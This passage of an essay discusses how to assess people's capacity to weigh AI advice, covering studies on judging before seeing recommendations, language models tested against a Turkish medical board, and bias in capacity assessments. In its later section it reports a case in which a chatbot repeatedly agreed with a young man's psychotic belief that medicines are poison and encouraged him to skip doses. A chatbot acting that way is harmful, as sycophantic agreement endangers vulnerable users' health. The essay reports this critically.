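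Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. Trainees who saw the recommendation first copied the misleading ones completely 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent for those who had to record their own judgement first. When the advice was good, the two groups chose the right plan and reason about equally often (66.2 and 65.2 percent).

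That one-point difference is not statistically significant, but it could matter for a tool that is usually right. If the same rates applied to the 10,000 app users, deciding first would stop about 105 people from following wrong advice and lead about 95 more to miss out on correct advice. The true loss could be much larger or zero, since Yan didn't design the trial to show that the two orders work equally well with good advice. The trial wasn't preregistered either, so outsiders couldn't check the analysis against a published plan.

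Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements about violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some research suggests such steps can make people rely on automation more, and also mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts.

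Just warning people would be easier, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings can reduce how much of an AI's bias people take on. But a permanent disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window probably does little. Every student in the trial by Tao and colleagues saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions.

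The evidence justifies trying a design that requires users to give a reason or make their own judgement first when advice is risky, such as advice to change a dose. Requiring either step for every answer could tire people out, as constant permission prompts do. The assessor should then repeat the experiment with right and wrong advice, because a design that worked for students' proposals may not work for medicines.

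### Who should assess?

Since assessments take time and skill, people may want to hand them to an AI. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reach the same conclusions as experts, using 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a medical board of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a forensic doctor. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read a summary of each case and the relevant law, then chose one of five outcomes, such as guardianship, a legal adviser or no restriction.

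Gemini agreed with the board most often, in 86.3 percent of cases, although the differences between the models could have been due to chance. The board recommended guardianship for mental disorder in 65.8 percent of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the board just as often, which makes Gemini's result less impressive.

The models were least accurate on guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness, at 29.6 percent. Under Turkish law, a person must request this kind of guardianship herself, but the summaries didn't record whether she had. The models therefore lacked a fact about what she wanted and had no way to get it from her.

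They also depended on human experts for the facts they did have. Specialists had examined each patient, and others had summarized the findings. Agreeing with the board's recommendation doesn't prove a model right, since a court makes the final decision. The study gives some reason to use a model for a second opinion on a file, but no reason to let one interview Walter and decide.

Bias is a further problem. American doctors are more likely to request a formal capacity evaluation for minority patients, according to *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023). An AI trained on past assessments could learn this pattern, and the doctor using it might not be able to tell. The disparity may be partly because doctors overestimate how much medical language their patients understand, especially when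 the patients are Black. A doctor may then explain something badly and mistake the patient's confusion for incapacity.

MacIntyre and colleagues also suggest that AI could reveal that a hospital refers some groups more often than others, suggest which patients need a fuller evaluation, or identify patients who only need a better explanation. These uses seem reasonable as long as a low score leads to a conversation and never directly to a verdict. Even then, someone has to check whether the AI flags some groups more often without good reason.

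Human assessors can be unfair in a way that is harder to measure. In *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025) argue that assessing a person's capacity always involves deciding whether to believe her. Someone with a diagnosis starts at a disadvantage because the diagnosis is often why people doubt her.

Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra discuss an English case about a woman they call Anna, who had diabetes, a mild learning disability and a suspected personality disorder. She wanted to leave a care home and had written her own plan for the support she would need. A psychiatrist concluded that she lacked capacity, partly because of her "extreme egocentricity and rigidity". Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra think he didn't treat her as a credible source about her own life. But another of his reasons was that her plan was impossible to carry out and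 she couldn't see this. Even so, before calling a person rigid, an assessor should consider whether she is right and tired of repeating herself.

AI advice often leaves a written record, which is a protection Anna didn't have. If Walter says the app told him to wait a week and everyone assumes he is confused, the assessor should read the conversation before judging whether Walter's account is believable. He should also ask Walter what matters to him about the decision, since an assessor who writes all the questions also decides which facts count.

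When assessing a product, the assessor should be independent of the company and involve likely users in deciding how serious each mistake is. When assessing a person, the assessor should know how the AI system works, have nothing to gain from the result, and involve someone who knows the person well. The person should also be able to ask for a second assessment by a different assessor.

### When a person's state changes

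A careful assessment by the right person can still be out of date within weeks. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks after starting antipsychotic tablets, he had improved only a little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah. When he worried about the medicine, the chatbot repeatedly supported his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

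His doctors told him they were concerned that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk, but they didn't argue with him about whether it was right. In weekly sessions, they explained that such chatbots tend to agree with their users. He and his parents agreed to replace the tablets with long-acting injections, so that he no longer had to decide about his medicine every day. He also helped write a safety plan, which included deleting his chat history, turning off the chatbot's memory and joining a support group that met in person. Over about three months, his delusions became less intense, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

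If an assessor had asked him how the chatbot might be wrong, his answer in the sixth week would probably have been very different from his answer three months later. Neither answer would have settled whether he could weigh the chatbot's advice in general. Even early on, he could take part in some decisions, such as the switch to injections, while being badly misled about others.

This is a single case, and his treatment, chatbot use and social life all changed at about the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped most. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also note that the tablets may have failed for other reasons, such as his lack of insight into his illness. But the case does show that one test isn't enough to assess a state that changes over time.

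For someone like him, the assessor should date each result, repeat the test when his condition or treatment changes, and put off any decision that can safely wait until he is better. While he is well, he can decide what should happen if he gets worse. He might ask his sister to look at his chats if he starts missing appointments, or set up the chatbot to give him his clinic's number whenever he asks about stopping his medicine.

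The chatbot may also change. A company can update the model overnight, and a chatbot with memory may answer someone who has talked to it for months differently from a tester with a new account. The assessor should therefore repeat the product tests after each major update and include some long conversations with memory switched on.
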